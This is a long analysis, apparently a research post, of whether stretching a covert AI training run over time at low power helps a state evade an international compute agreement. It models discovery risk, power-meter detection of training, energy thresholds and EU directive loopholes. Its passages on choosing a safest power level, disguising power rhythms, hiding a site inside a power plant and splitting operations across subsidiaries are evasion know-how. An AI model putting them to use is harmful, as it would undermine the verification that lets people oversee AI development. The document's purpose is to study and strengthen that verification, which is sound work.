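If the agreement caps capability outright, the best legal models stop becoming more capable. A state that trains past the cap then ends up ahead of everyone who obeys it, whether the run takes 90 days or 380, so lag does little to hold states to the agreement. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter argued that the United States and China would each always gain power by exceeding the level that suits them both. The commenter thought fear of AI would only lead them to agree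 on a lower cap, which they would still have reason to break. Another replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would gain by breaking them.

The situation is different if legal development continues. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. Development would continue under supervision, with most of the improvement coming from added computing power. In a podcast summary, Rodriguez and Cox report that the scenario's authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening.

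In one branch of the scenario, China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The AI Futures Project assumes the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and that roughly half are used for AI research and development. The covert project therefore has about 0.25% of the world's stock and 0.5% of the computing used for AI research.

Half a million chips could plausibly go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, though not necessarily for any secret project. The scenario's worldwide figure is more of an assumption. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 20 million H100-equivalents so far, so the scenario needs a tenfold increase. If an agreement froze the world's stock at 20 million, the covert project would have one fortieth of it.

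A 10 MW site would be much further behind. Half a million H100-equivalents, about 65 times what the site holds, could finish the reference run in six days. The 100 million H100-equivalents used for legal research could finish it in under an hour. In that world, a 10^26 FLOP model would be of little use to a state trying to get ahead, even if the run stayed hidden.

### How much leaked algorithms help

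Plan A requires companies to publish their research, so a covert project could read nearly all of it. One commenter was therefore baffled by the covert project's schedule. By the commenter's reading, the pause begins about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence, yet the covert project needs more than ten years, until about 2044, to do that last year of work.

The AI Futures Project answered that progress depends heavily on computing power, and the covert project has very little of it. Limiting leaks is also one of the main reasons Plan A relies on more computing instead of better algorithms, since a cheat can use a published method but can't copy a data centre. The AI Futures Project also expects publication to discourage companies from investing in algorithms, because they couldn't keep the results to themselves. According to another commenter, one of the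 scenario's authors has since accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress will have to come from regulation.

Critics doubt that either will slow covert projects enough. One points out that researchers have long published their best ideas, including the transformer, and thinks they will probably publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which every covert project would then have immediately. A commenter who disagrees estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports this view. If it is correct, a covert project could read every paper and still be unable to use much of what it learned.

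Separating lag from delay resolves part of this dispute. Suppose someone publishes a method that cuts the computing needed to reach any given capability to a tenth. The covert project's delay shrinks. But the legal projects use the same method and still have 200 times as much computing for research, so the lag stays roughly the same. Leaks would close the gap only if the new method made computing power matter less, or if the agreement banned legal projects from using it.

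For an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence, the shorter delay may be the bigger worry. A covert project that reaches superintelligence in 2035 is dangerous even if it is years behind the legal projects in every other respect. Leaks of new methods also seem to matter, since cutting off access to those methods added about three years to the reference run's 1 MW schedule.

Secrecy might not solve the problem. The critic who fears an efficient algorithm proposed restricting publication and placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter objected that both governments, the two actors best able to run a large covert project, would then learn of any breakthrough.

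Another proposal would limit computing power by destroying many existing chips and the machines that make new ones. That would slow a legal race if the agreement collapsed, but it would also leave a covert project less far behind. The AI Futures Project thinks 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might give it a real one after a long shutdown. By 2040, the hidden project might have improved its algorithms by a factor of ten or a hundred while nobody else was allowed to advance.

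The commenter who made the proposal is less worried. He thinks a state would need new factories, robots and weapons to turn a better model into power, and that others would notice them in a world without advanced computing. He also expects most of the hidden chips to fail within about five years, a higher failure rate than in the replacement records Zeoli collected. The AI Futures Project says the outcome isn't obvious, and it probably depends on how much a very capable model could do without new industry.

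### An actor who needs a fixed capability

Competitive lag hardly matters to some actors. A government or armed group might want a model that can break into a particular kind of computer system or help design a weapon, and have no use for a better one. It would still care how long it had to wait for that model.

Open-weight models are a more serious alternative. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Open models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, so an actor who wants what the best closed models can do today could probably download an open model that does it before finishing a 380-day run. While open releases continue, the actor has little reason to train in secret unless developers withhold the capability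 it wants.

If releases stop, the hidden run becomes attractive again, because 290 days is a short wait for something the actor can't get elsewhere. The run also gets cheaper the later it starts. One commenter on *AI 2040* estimates that a system costing $1 billion to train and run would cost $1–10 million after a five-year pause. Epoch AI's rates of improvement for chip performance per dollar (1.35 times a year) and algorithms (3 times a year) imply that the cost would fall by a factor of about 1,100 over five years, to nearly $1 million. The cost would fall less if the pause slowed research, and less still if it raised chip prices.

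Lag can still matter to this actor indirectly, because others may use their better models for defence. A model that was good at finding software flaws when its training began may find far fewer a year later if defenders have used a model 11 points better to repair them. The Firefox attacks would be harder to prevent this way, because they exploited the delay between a fix being published and users' computers receiving it. A defender with a better model can write the fix sooner, but users remain exposed until they install it.

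## Whether a longer run is more likely to be found

The reference run takes 290 days longer at 10 MW than at 42 MW. Rahman writes that a slower run gives whistleblowers, inspectors and intelligence agencies more time to discover it, which gives a developer hiding the run a reason to hurry, but that doing the same computation faster takes more hardware, sites and money, so there is more to notice at any one time.

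Rahman puts no numbers on either effect, but expects some cheats to attempt long runs anyway, including those training the most capable models. Rahman also considers the assumption of a two-year run generous to the cheat, because the chance of getting caught grows as the run goes on. A cheat worried about this could stop after six months and accept a worse model, which in Rahman's cases would still be well over the legal limits.

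### A simple model of discovery

Whether stretching a run helps avoid detection depends on how much harder a site is to find when it draws less power. The following simple model, which is not a published result, illustrates this.

Suppose a site runs some risk of discovery in every year it operates. Part of that risk, h, does not depend on power, such as the risk that an employee talks or a spy intercepts a message. The rest, kP^a, comes from things that grow with power, such as cooling equipment, heat and grid records. Here P is the site's power in megawatts, k reflects how good the searchers are, and a determines how quickly this part of the risk falls as power is reduced. Halving the power halves this part of the risk if a = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if a = 2.

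**discovery rate per year = h + kP^a**

Over a run of length T, the expected number of discoveries is this rate multiplied by T. The run's energy E is fixed, so P = E/T, and therefore

**expected discoveries = hT + kE^a × T^(1−a)**

The expected number can be more than one. If discoveries are independent and arrive at a steady rate, the chance of at least one before the run ends is

**chance of discovery = 1 − e^(−expected discoveries)**

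The first term, hT, always grows as the run gets longer. The second term shrinks only if a is greater than 1. At a = 1, the extra time exactly cancels the benefit of lower power. Below 1, both terms grow, so a longer run is riskier.

When a is greater than 1, there is a power level at which the total risk is lowest. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives

**safest power = (h ÷ ((a − 1) × k))^(1/a)**

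A cheat's best choice of power doesn't depend on the energy E, only on how the regime looks for sites. A cheat planning a run ten times as large should therefore use the same power for ten times as long, and a regime's designer can guess what power a careful cheat would choose without knowing how big the secret run is.

For illustration, take a = 2 and h = 0.1 a year, and suppose that the two parts of the risk are equal at 10 MW. No data fix any of these values. With them, the safest power is 10 MW, and the reference run fares as follows:

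| Facility power | Duration | Expected discoveries unrelated to power | Expected discoveries related to power | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 MW | 90 days | 0.02 | 0.44 | 37% |
| 21 MW | 180 days | 0.05 | 0.22 | 23% |
| 10 MW | 380 days | 0.10 | 0.10 | 19% |
| 5 MW | 2.1 years | 0.21 | 0.05 | 23% |
| 1 MW | 10.4 years | 1.04 | 0.01 | 65% |

Stretching the run from 90 days to 380 halves the chance of discovery, but stretching it to a decade makes discovery more likely than not. The risk changes little between 5 and 20 MW, so someone cheating doesn't need to know the best power level exactly.

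The safest power level is the same for a larger run, but the risk of discovery is higher. At 10 MW, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 5.2 years and has a 65% chance of discovery. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes four days and has about a 0.2% chance, though that figure leaves out the months of building beforehand.

### What determines the exponent

The cheater in Rahman's scenario spreads the computing over many small sites, so a faster run needs more sites instead of bigger ones. If each site is equally easy to find, and finding one exposes the whole operation, then ten sites running for a year carry the same risk as five running for two years. In the model, a is 1, and going slower doesn't reduce the risk. Rahman's argument for long runs therefore depends on something else, such as a risk that grows faster than the number of sites, or the risk of buying all that hardware.

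For a single site, a can be much higher, at least over part of the range. Around 10 MW, where satellites stop being dependable, a small reduction in power could make a site much harder to find. But a site looks like a hospital or an office at both 1 MW and 0.5 MW, so a is probably close to zero between those levels, and a longer run just allows more time for the site to be found.

The real relationship may therefore be closer to a step than a smooth curve. In an extreme version, satellites would find sites above 10 MW at the 42 MW rate in the table and never find smaller ones. A run just under 10 MW would then have a 10% chance of discovery, while a 1 MW run would still have a 65% chance, so a cheater would reduce power only to just below the detection limit.

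In practice the step would be blurred. 404 Media quotes a warning that the model used to estimate the cooling capacity of American data centres can be off by up to a factor of two in either direction, so a 10 MW site could look like one of 5 MW or 20 MW. Epoch AI also told 404 Media that larger data centres are more likely to appear in news reports, while some sites are so obscure that no news story, rumour or database mentions them.

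Buying chips and building the site also carry a risk of discovery, which depends on the size of the site but not on how long the run lasts. If each megawatt of capacity adds 0.01 expected discoveries before training starts, the chance of discovery rises from 37% to 59% at 42 MW and from 19% to 26% at 10 MW, but stays at 65% at 1 MW. The power level with the lowest chance of discovery falls to about 7 MW. That level now depends on the size of the run, because a one-off risk matters less when the run lasts for years.

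### Trying other values

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out the risk from buying and building. When *a* changes, the power-related risk stays at 0.1 a year for a 10 MW site.

| Assumption | 42 MW, 90 days | 10 MW, 380 days | 1 MW, 10.4 years | Safest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 37% | 19% | 65% | 10 MW |
| a = 1 | 12% | 19% | 68% | As high as possible |
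| a = 3 | 84% | 19% | 65% | 8 MW |
| h = 0.01 a year | 36% | 11% | 11% | 3 MW |
| h = 0.3 a year | 40% | 34% | 96% | 17 MW |
| k ten times higher | 99% | 68% | 68% | 3 MW |
| k ten times lower | 7% | 11% | 65% | 32 MW |

Going from 42 MW to 10 MW lowers the risk in five of the seven rows. It raises the risk when a is 1, and when searchers are so bad at spotting power use that even a 42 MW site is fairly safe. The 1 MW result depends almost entirely on h. If informants and spies find one site in a hundred each year instead of one in ten, a ten-year run at 1 MW is no riskier than a one-year run at 10 MW.

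Treating h as independent of size is probably too simple. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists common objections to the idea that a company could hide a sudden acceleration in its AI research, and one is that leaks become more likely as more people know. A smaller site needs fewer people, but staff numbers shrink less than power does, because even a 1 MW site needs guards, managers and someone who can fix the servers. Suppose the site has 100 staff at 42 MW, 50 at 10 MW and 15 at 1 MW, and each person has a 0.2% chance per year of revealing the project. The chance of discovery at 1 MW then falls from 65% to 28%, and the other two hardly change. Over ten years, though, some of those 15 people would leave and be replaced, so more than 15 people would end up knowing the secret.

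The model also assumes that every site is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half of all owners are so careful that nobody who works for them ever talks, and the other half face twice the usual risk, so that h still averages 0.1. The chance of discovery at 1 MW drops to 44%, because searchers find the careless owners early and more time helps much less after that. At 10 MW the chance stays at about 18%, since a year isn't long enough for the difference to show.

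Two further complications matter more for policy.

The first is that discovery takes time to act on. Someone has to confirm a tip, get permission to inspect and persuade other governments. Rahman also warns that a regulator who finds a site may not be able to prove that it is part of a training run. If all this takes 60 days, only discoveries made at least 60 days before the end can stop the run. The chance of stopping the 90-day run falls from 37% to 14%, while the chance of stopping the 380-day run falls only from 19% to 16%. On these numbers the stretched run is slightly easier to stop, although it is harder to find. (A late discovery could still lead to punishment, but by then the developer may have copied the finished model elsewhere.)

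A cheat also doesn't have to start training straight away. At 1 MW, the fastest plan was to wait about 21 months and then train for just under eight. If nothing reveals the project during the wait, its chance of discovery is about 6%, compared with 65% for a run that starts now. If the people involved can reveal it during the wait as well, the chance is about 22%. For the same plan at 10 MW, the chances are 12% and 15%, respectively.

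So the high risk at 1 MW comes mostly from starting immediately. A treaty that slowed progress in chips and algorithms would bring back some of that risk. At the rates of progress assumed earlier under a treaty, the 1 MW developer finishes after 5.5 years even if it waits the optimal time before starting, and the chance of discovery is between 20% and 43%.

### What published estimates imply

The AI Futures Project has probably come closest to estimating these risks, in a supplement on covert projects that accompanies its Plan A scenario. Its forecasters assume that China begins a competent effort to divert chips a year before the agreement and that American enforcement is also competent. They estimate that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Astral Codex Ten, summarising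 the supplement, says the two governments could locate all but 1.5% of existing chips.

If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, the 32,500 chips in the 90-day run are 0.16% of the total, and the 7,700 in the stretched run are 0.04%. The first share is near the bottom of the forecasters' range, and the second is below it. In the scenario, the world has ten times as many chips by 2029, which puts both shares far below the range. A competent state could therefore probably divert enough chips for either run, and stretching the run would make diverting them only a little safer.

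The estimate covers only the diversion, not the later years of operation. For those years, the AI Futures Project's judgement is qualitative. It thinks a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be discovered by 2040 even without new technology such as reliable lie detectors, though it is less sure of this than of discovery with such technology.

Suppose "very likely" means 90% over the 11 years from 2029. That implies a discovery rate of about 0.21 a year, but it doesn't determine the rate for a much smaller project. If size makes no difference, h is the full 0.21, and the reference run at 10 MW has about a 20% chance of discovery. If the rate is proportional to the number of chips, the chance is only 0.3%.

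Chip smuggling offers some evidence about real behaviour. Epoch AI counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and investigative reporting suggest had gone missing or reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, which would mean that a bit under half of the smuggled computing power had left some public trace. The share would be less than a fifth if the total were 1.6 million, the top of its range.

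This is a higher rate of exposure than might be expected for something everyone involved wants to hide, and intelligence agencies presumably know of more cases. But the exposure mostly concerns sales and shipments. Learning that a dealer sent servers to the wrong country reveals little about which building they are in or what they are computing. The evidence is consistent with a sizeable risk of detection when buying chips, which would favour stretching a run because it takes fewer of them.

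### How much risk would deter a cheat

A 19% chance of discovery may be enough to deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post on verification, borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. This adversary will cheat only if it can avoid getting caught. It gives up when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the expected gain from cheating.

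By that rule, a 19% chance of getting caught deters a government if its loss from being caught would be more than about five times what it hopes to gain. At 37%, the loss must be about 2.7 times the gain, and at 65%, about 1.5 times. Stretching the run from 90 days to 380 therefore roughly doubles the penalty needed for deterrence.

The AI Futures Project thinks that, in its scenario, China would have little reason to attempt a covert project. To succeed, the project would have to escape detection and progress fast enough to matter, and the forecasters put the chance of both at less than 10%. That figure doesn't give the chance of detection, because it combines the two conditions. A commenter objects that China might want the agreement simply to slow America down, in which case it would come out ahead whether or not a covert project succeeded.

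The objection seems right about the gain but doesn't fully account for what China could lose. If America discovered the project and left the agreement, China would lose the slowdown it wanted. The deterrent would be weak only if China expected America to stay in regardless, or to discover the project too late to matter.

### Sites that already have a meter

The calculations so far concern undeclared sites. At a declared data centre, an inspector may be able to install a power meter, and the problem changes from finding the building to working out what its chips are doing.

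*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a method for detecting training from the regular pattern in its power use rather than the amount of power or energy it uses. In a typical large run, the chips compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. A meter on the building's supply can pick up the cycle. Answering users' requests also makes the power vary, but without a steady cycle, because requests of different lengths keep arriving and finishing.

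Runs are harder to find when their beat drifts. Each cycle ends only when the slowest chip finishes, so an overheating processor or a congested cable can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. In the researchers' tests, a method that looked for a single fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a steady beat, but only 23% when the beat drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

They therefore borrowed a technique from passive sonar and searches for gravitational waves. It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping 16-second pieces and measures which frequencies stand out in each. It then finds the strongest path from one piece to the next, with a penalty for sudden changes of frequency. A real training run produces a strong path that moves gradually, while random variation in power doesn't.

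When the operator wasn't trying to hide anything, this method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. A household-style meter that records total consumption every half hour would be no use.

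The researchers tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, and the most effective one needed 93% more computation in a small training test, which would turn a 380-day run into one of about two years. They then tested how much longer observation helped against that disguise:

| Length of observation | Disguised runs detected |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 27% |
| 1 hour | 44% |
| 6 hours | 75% |
| 24 hours | 87% |

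The longer tests combine evidence from successive five-minute recordings. Detection rises more slowly than one might expect from the first row, partly because these tests use a stricter standard, allowing a false alarm at only one honest site in a thousand, and partly because successive recordings of the same run are not independent. Some runs were hard to detect in every recording, and for 25 of the 200 runs the evidence did not build up on average, so watching for a month wouldn't have helped. The same thing happens in the discovery model when some owners are much more careful than others.

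All these results come from simulated data. The researchers generated the training loads from an existing model based on published measurements, but they built the model of user requests themselves and have not checked it against a real data centre. They have not yet tested the method with a meter at a working facility. Other repetitive work, such as processing a large batch of documents in step, can produce a similar beat, so an alarm is a reason to look more closely but does not prove that training is taking place.

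If the method works as well in practice, the length of a run hardly matters at a metered site. One day of observation is enough to catch most of the runs the method can catch, and even the 90-day run lasts much longer than that.

Stretching could still make the signal repeat more slowly. If 7,700 chips share the work that 32,500 did, and the amount of data between updates stays the same, each cycle takes about four times as long. A signal that repeated about once a second would then repeat about every four seconds, which is slower than the range the researchers searched. At 1 MW, it would repeat less than once every half minute. The researchers note that a verifier can look for slower signals by analysing longer pieces of the recording, and a regime concerned about stretched runs should do this from the start.

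A stretched run might also account for only a small part of a large site's load. The method detected every run that used at least a fifth of the AI load behind the meter, but the researchers did not test smaller shares. A 10 MW run at a 150 MW data centre would be about 7% of the total. Separate meters on each building or row of servers would keep the run's share higher, but would require more equipment to install and protect.

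## Thresholds on cumulative energy

A meter at a declared site also records how much energy the site has used in total. Since stretching lowers a run's power and leaves its energy alone, an obvious remedy is to limit energy instead. The argument has three steps:

1. A training run of a given size needs a roughly fixed amount of energy.
2. Stretching the run lowers its power but hardly changes its energy.
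3. A limit on energy therefore catches a stretched run as surely as a fast one.

The first two steps are sound. A smaller cluster may use slightly less energy for the same work, but a limit with any margin would allow for that. The third step depends on further conditions. Someone has to add up the energy used over the whole run, which requires a meter at every site involved. High energy use also has to be a sign of training, and the limit has to fall as the energy needed for a given capability falls.

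### Why the period matters

An energy limit normally applies to a stated period, such as a year. Dividing the limit by the period gives a power:

**average power allowed = energy limit ÷ period**

The reference run needs 91 GWh. A limit of 91 GWh a year works out at 10.4 MW, because a year has 8,760 hours. At 10 MW the run uses only 87.6 GWh a year, so it passes an annual limit set at exactly the energy it needs. For any run at steady power,

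**shortest run within the limit = period × run's energy ÷ energy limit**

If the limit equals the run's energy, the run only has to last as long as the period.

| Period for a limit of 91 GWh | Average power allowed | H100s that could run continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 42 MW | 32,500 |
| 1 year | 10.4 MW | 8,000 |
| 3 years | 3.5 MW | 2,700 |
| 10 years | 1.04 MW | 800 |

An annual energy limit is in effect a limit on average power, which makes it slightly weaker than a limit on peak power. A site that never draws more than 10.4 MW can't use more than 91 GWh in a year, so any site that exceeds a 91 GWh annual limit would also exceed a 10.4 MW power limit. But a developer could draw 42 MW for 80 days, which would break the power limit, and use only 81 GWh, which is within the annual energy limit.

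That tolerance is useful for honest owners, who may need high power for a few days to test equipment. Energy is also easier to check afterwards, since an electricity bill records it, while a brief peak in power may go unrecorded. These are good administrative reasons to count energy, but they don't help against a run at steady power. A new energy limit catches a stretched run that the old power limit missed only because it allows a lower average power, and a lower power limit would have caught the run too.

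A threshold on cumulative energy can cover slower runs if it has a longer period or a lower limit. A limit of 91 GWh over ten years and a limit of 9.1 GWh a year both allow a steady 1.04 MW. The lower limit is better because a run exceeds it sooner. A 42 MW run passes 9.1 GWh after nine days but reaches 91 GWh only on its last day, when the model is finished. Any limit meant to stop a run, rather than just record it, has to be well below the energy the run needs.

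Setting the limit per calendar year creates another loophole. If a developer starts the unstretched 90-day run in mid-November, it uses about 45 GWh before New Year and about 45 GWh after, so even this run stays below a 50 GWh limit. A rolling limit, which always counts the previous 365 days, avoids this.

Developers could still evade a cumulative energy limit if its period were as long as the longest run worth attempting. Under Rahman's assumptions about a treaty, a run is worth continuing for up to 740 days. A limit of 91 GWh over 740 days allows an average of 5.1 MW, so a developer could stay within it by spreading a run over the full 740 days, which is no longer than Rahman's rates recommend. A longer period would catch slower runs, but also more sites that have never trained anything.

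With no period at all, the count starts when a site opens and never resets, so every steady load eventually reaches the limit. A 1 MW site reaches the 91 GWh limit in 10.4 years, whether it is a hospital or a data centre. Meta's 150 MW data centre uses that much every 25 days.

Counting energy per training run instead of per year would, in principle, keep developers from staying below the threshold by stretching a run over more years. But regulators would then need to know how much of the site's electricity each run used, which a meter on the building can't show. If they had that information, they could count each run's computation directly.

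### Meters and owners

A threshold on cumulative energy works where someone reads a meter. At a declared data centre, the owner reports the total and an inspector can check it against the electricity bill. A developer who kept the site at 9.9 MW to avoid a 10 MW reporting threshold would still have to report under a limit of 40 GWh a year, which is equivalent to an average draw of about 4.6 MW.

A threshold on cumulative energy does not help detect undeclared sites. Satellite detection is still unreliable below about 10 MW, so a 5 MW site could be missed under either type of threshold. An owner willing to ignore a power threshold could also ignore an energy threshold.

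Electricity companies could narrow this gap, because they already meter their customers. A regime could require them to report everyone who uses more than a certain amount in a year, including owners who never declared anything. However, the list would also include every cold store and hotel that uses as much. Treaty designers worry most about cheating by governments, and a government that cheats probably owns or controls the electricity company.

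A hidden site can also avoid the company's meter. Wasil and colleagues list putting the data centre inside a power plant as one way to evade energy monitoring. A plant normally uses some of its own output to run pumps and fans, and 10 MW is 1% of what a large reactor produces. An outside agency that measured only the electricity leaving the plant would have to notice that 1% was missing.

Even if the meters are accurate, someone has to add up the energy used at all the sites. Ten data centres of 1 MW each, linked over a network, can do the same work as one of 10 MW. Under an annual limit of 20 GWh per site, each of the ten uses less than half of its allowance, while the group uses 88 GWh. A limit on the operator's total would catch this if the regulator knew which sites had the same operator. A developer who rented chips from ten unrelated companies would be harder to catch, since each company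 would report only its own consumption and might not know about the others.

### The European Union's thresholds

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive (Council of the EU, 2023) is a convenient test case because it already uses both kinds of threshold. It places duties on companies based on their annual energy use and on data centres based on their installed power. Its purpose is to save energy rather than to control AI.

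The energy thresholds apply to a company's average annual energy use over the previous three years, counting all forms of energy, including fuel. A company that averages more than 85 terajoules (TJ) a year, or about 23.6 GWh, must set up an energy management system and have an independent body certify it. One that averages more than 10 TJ, or about 2.8 GWh, must have an energy audit at least every four years, unless it already has such a system.

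Under a separate article, owners must publish information each year about any data centre whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW, regardless of how much the equipment actually uses.

| Duty | Threshold | Equivalent steady power of the whole site | Reference run just below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy management system | 85 TJ a year (23.6 GWh) | 2.7 MW | 3.9 years |
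| Data centre reporting | 500 kW of installed computing equipment | about 0.63 MW | about 17 years |
| Energy audit | 10 TJ a year (2.78 GWh) | 0.32 MW | 33 years |

The middle row assumes that 80% of the site's electricity reaches the computing equipment. The last column assumes that the developer starts now with H100s and changes nothing.

These figures are still current. WKO's *Energieeffizienz wird Pflicht*, a guide from the Austrian Economic Chamber, gives the same 10 and 85 TJ, though it says that Austria has missed the deadline for writing them into national law. Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026) describes a data centre rating scheme that the European Commission proposed in September 2026 and that keeps the 500 kW threshold. A wider revision may follow, as The Brussels Times' *EU energy efficiency rules face overhaul amid changing tech, global pressures* (2026) reports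 that the Commission planned to propose post-2030 rules in the last quarter of 2026.

The threshold of 85 TJ a year seems strict enough to catch the reference run if a company completes it within three years. Even if the company used no other energy, it would average 30 GWh, or 109 TJ, a year. To stay below the threshold with a steady load, it would have to draw less than 2.7 MW and take nearly four years. But if chips and methods improve at the rates assumed earlier, a company that waited for better ones could finish the run below 2.7 MW within about 1.8 years of today.

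Newer chips make it simpler to stay below the 85 TJ threshold for an energy management system. The threshold applies to average annual consumption over three years, so a company can use about 71 GWh in that period, even if it uses all of it in a few weeks. On GB200s, the reference run needs only about 48 GWh, which averages 58 TJ a year over three years. A company with no other consumption could therefore do the whole run at full speed without needing an energy management system, though it would still exceed the 10 TJ threshold for an audit.

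The directive partly addresses this. If a company uses more than 85 TJ in any single year, national authorities must have access to that information. The GB200 run would use about 172 TJ, well over that threshold. However, the wording is slightly unclear because it refers to companies "as referred to" in the paragraph on the three-year average, which could be read to cover only companies already above that average.

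The thresholds' effect also depends on what counts as a company. Mondaq's *Energy Management Systems And Energy Audits* explains that the previous directive based its audit duty on company size, and Ireland applied the test to each Irish company separately, ignoring the rest of the corporate group. If a country applied the new thresholds the same way, an owner could split a 10 MW operation among five 2 MW subsidiaries, each using 63 TJ a year, which is below the upper threshold. With 32 subsidiaries, the owner could avoid the audits as well.

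The 500 kW rule for data centres is much harder to get under by stretching a run, because it is based on installed equipment and has a low threshold. But it applies to each data centre separately, and it exempts those used exclusively for defence and civil protection, where a government would be most likely to put a secret run.

The reports would also come late. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), owners submit them by 15 May each year, generally for the previous calendar year. If the 10 MW version of the reference run started on 1 January 2027, it would finish in the middle of January 2028, four months before the first report covering it was due. If it started in July, the first report would be due about two months before the run ended. The public can see only aggregated data, and the grades on the proposed label cover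 matters such as cooling overheads and water use.

The directive does not need to stop training runs, so these gaps are not a fault in it. An AI regime with the same structure would have the same gaps, but monthly reports, a rolling total and a rule that counted related companies together would close most of them.

### Energy used for other work

Exceeding the limit shows only that a site used a lot of electricity. The site might have used it to train a forbidden model, train a permitted one, answer users' questions, or mine cryptocurrency.

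Google's data centre in Omaha has about 237 MW for its computing equipment. At full load, that equipment would use as much energy as the reference run (91 GWh) in 16 days. Every large commercial data centre routinely exceeds a limit at that level, so the limit can't separate sites with a forbidden run from the rest. If one of 1,000 sites over the limit had a hidden forbidden run, the other 999 alarms would be false.

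How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after them. If the data centre's owner only has to fill in a form, each one creates a few days' work, and a regime can tolerate thousands. If each one brings foreign inspectors into a company's or military's data centre, a regime could probably tolerate far fewer.

Energy is a rough measure of the amount of training, even when the workload is known. 91 GWh is enough for about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 30% utilisation, or about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP on GB200s as efficient as Meta's. An inspector who knows which chips are used can narrow this range considerably, but finding out requires access to the building.

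Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for a beneficial purpose takes the same hardware as training one for criminal use, and that only the code and data differ. Shavit compares this with uranium enrichment, in which the same types of centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or, if run for longer and arranged differently, bomb material. A data centre's electricity use, like the number of centrifuges, is not enough to establish what the equipment is being used for.

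Shavit proposes recording the work itself instead. The chips' built-in software would occasionally save a copy of part of the model in memory, and the owner would keep a detailed record of each training run. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and check that every saved copy matched a declared run. This could enforce a limit on the total chip-hours used to train one model, which stays the same when a run is stretched over a longer period. The scheme would apply only to chips that inspectors knew about, so Shavit combines it with tracking of the chip supply.

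An energy total could be much more useful when combined with evidence that a site is training, such as logs or the pattern of its power draw over time. The total would then give a rough upper bound on how much training the site has done.

### How an energy limit ages

Better chips and algorithms keep reducing the energy needed to train a model of a given capability. At the rates used for the waiting calculations, 1.6 times a year for chips and 3 times for algorithms, that energy falls by a factor of 4.8 a year, or by half about every five months. A model that takes 91 GWh to train today would take 19 GWh next year and 4 GWh the year after.

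| Assumption | Yearly factor | Energy after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty slows both chips and algorithms | 1.6x | 57 GWh | 36 GWh | 23 GWh |
| No new chips, algorithms at 3x | 3x | 30 GWh | 10 GWh | 3.4 GWh |
| Rates used here | 4.8x | 19 GWh | 4 GWh | 0.8 GWh |
| Chips at 1.6x, algorithms at 10x | 16x | 6 GWh | 0.4 GWh | 0.02 GWh |

A regime could lower its limit every year to match. But a lower limit covers more ordinary consumers of electricity, and it soon covers a great many. As an annual limit, 91 GWh is equivalent to 10.4 MW and concerns perhaps a thousand or so data centres. After one year at 4.8x the limit is equivalent to 2.2 MW, and after two years to 0.45 MW. After three it is equivalent to 94 kW, which would take in millions of ordinary businesses. Within about two years, then, the regulator would have to choose between a limit that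 misses the model and one that covers half the supermarkets in the country. (A register of data centres would keep out the supermarkets, but only for owners who registered.)

Legislation also moves slowly by comparison. The EU directive gave companies three years from its entry into force, until October 2026, to complete their first audits. If the energy needed for a given capability falls 4.8x a year, it falls by a factor of about 110 in that time. A treaty could lower its limit automatically on a fixed schedule, but the drafters would have to guess the rate. If they assumed 4.8x and a freeze on chips held progress to 3x, their limit would be about four times too strict after three years. If chips kept improving at 1.6x and algorithms at 10x, it would be almost 40 times too lenient.

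A developer who waits benefits most from an ageing limit. At 1 MW, the fastest plan was to wait about 21 months and then train for just under eight months. That run uses 5.6 GWh, about 6% of what the same model would take today. A limit near 91 GWh would not catch it, whatever period the limit covered, unless the site also used a lot of energy for something else.

Whether the limit should fall over time depends on the agreement's purpose. An agreement meant to keep a particular capability out of reach, such as help with designing a weapon, has to lower the limit as the energy needed to train a model with that capability falls. An agreement meant only to give notice of the most advanced projects can leave the limit alone or even raise it, since those projects keep getting bigger. The second kind is far easier to administer, but it gives almost no protection against someone who catches up later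 at a small site.

Slowing progress would help more than adjusting the limit. In the table's first row, the energy needed falls by a factor of 4 in three years, rather than by a factor of 110. A limit equivalent to 10.4 MW would still have to come down to 2.6 MW over that time to cover the same model.

### Small diversions of nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with slow cheating for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert material from civilian plants to weapons. Its basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg.

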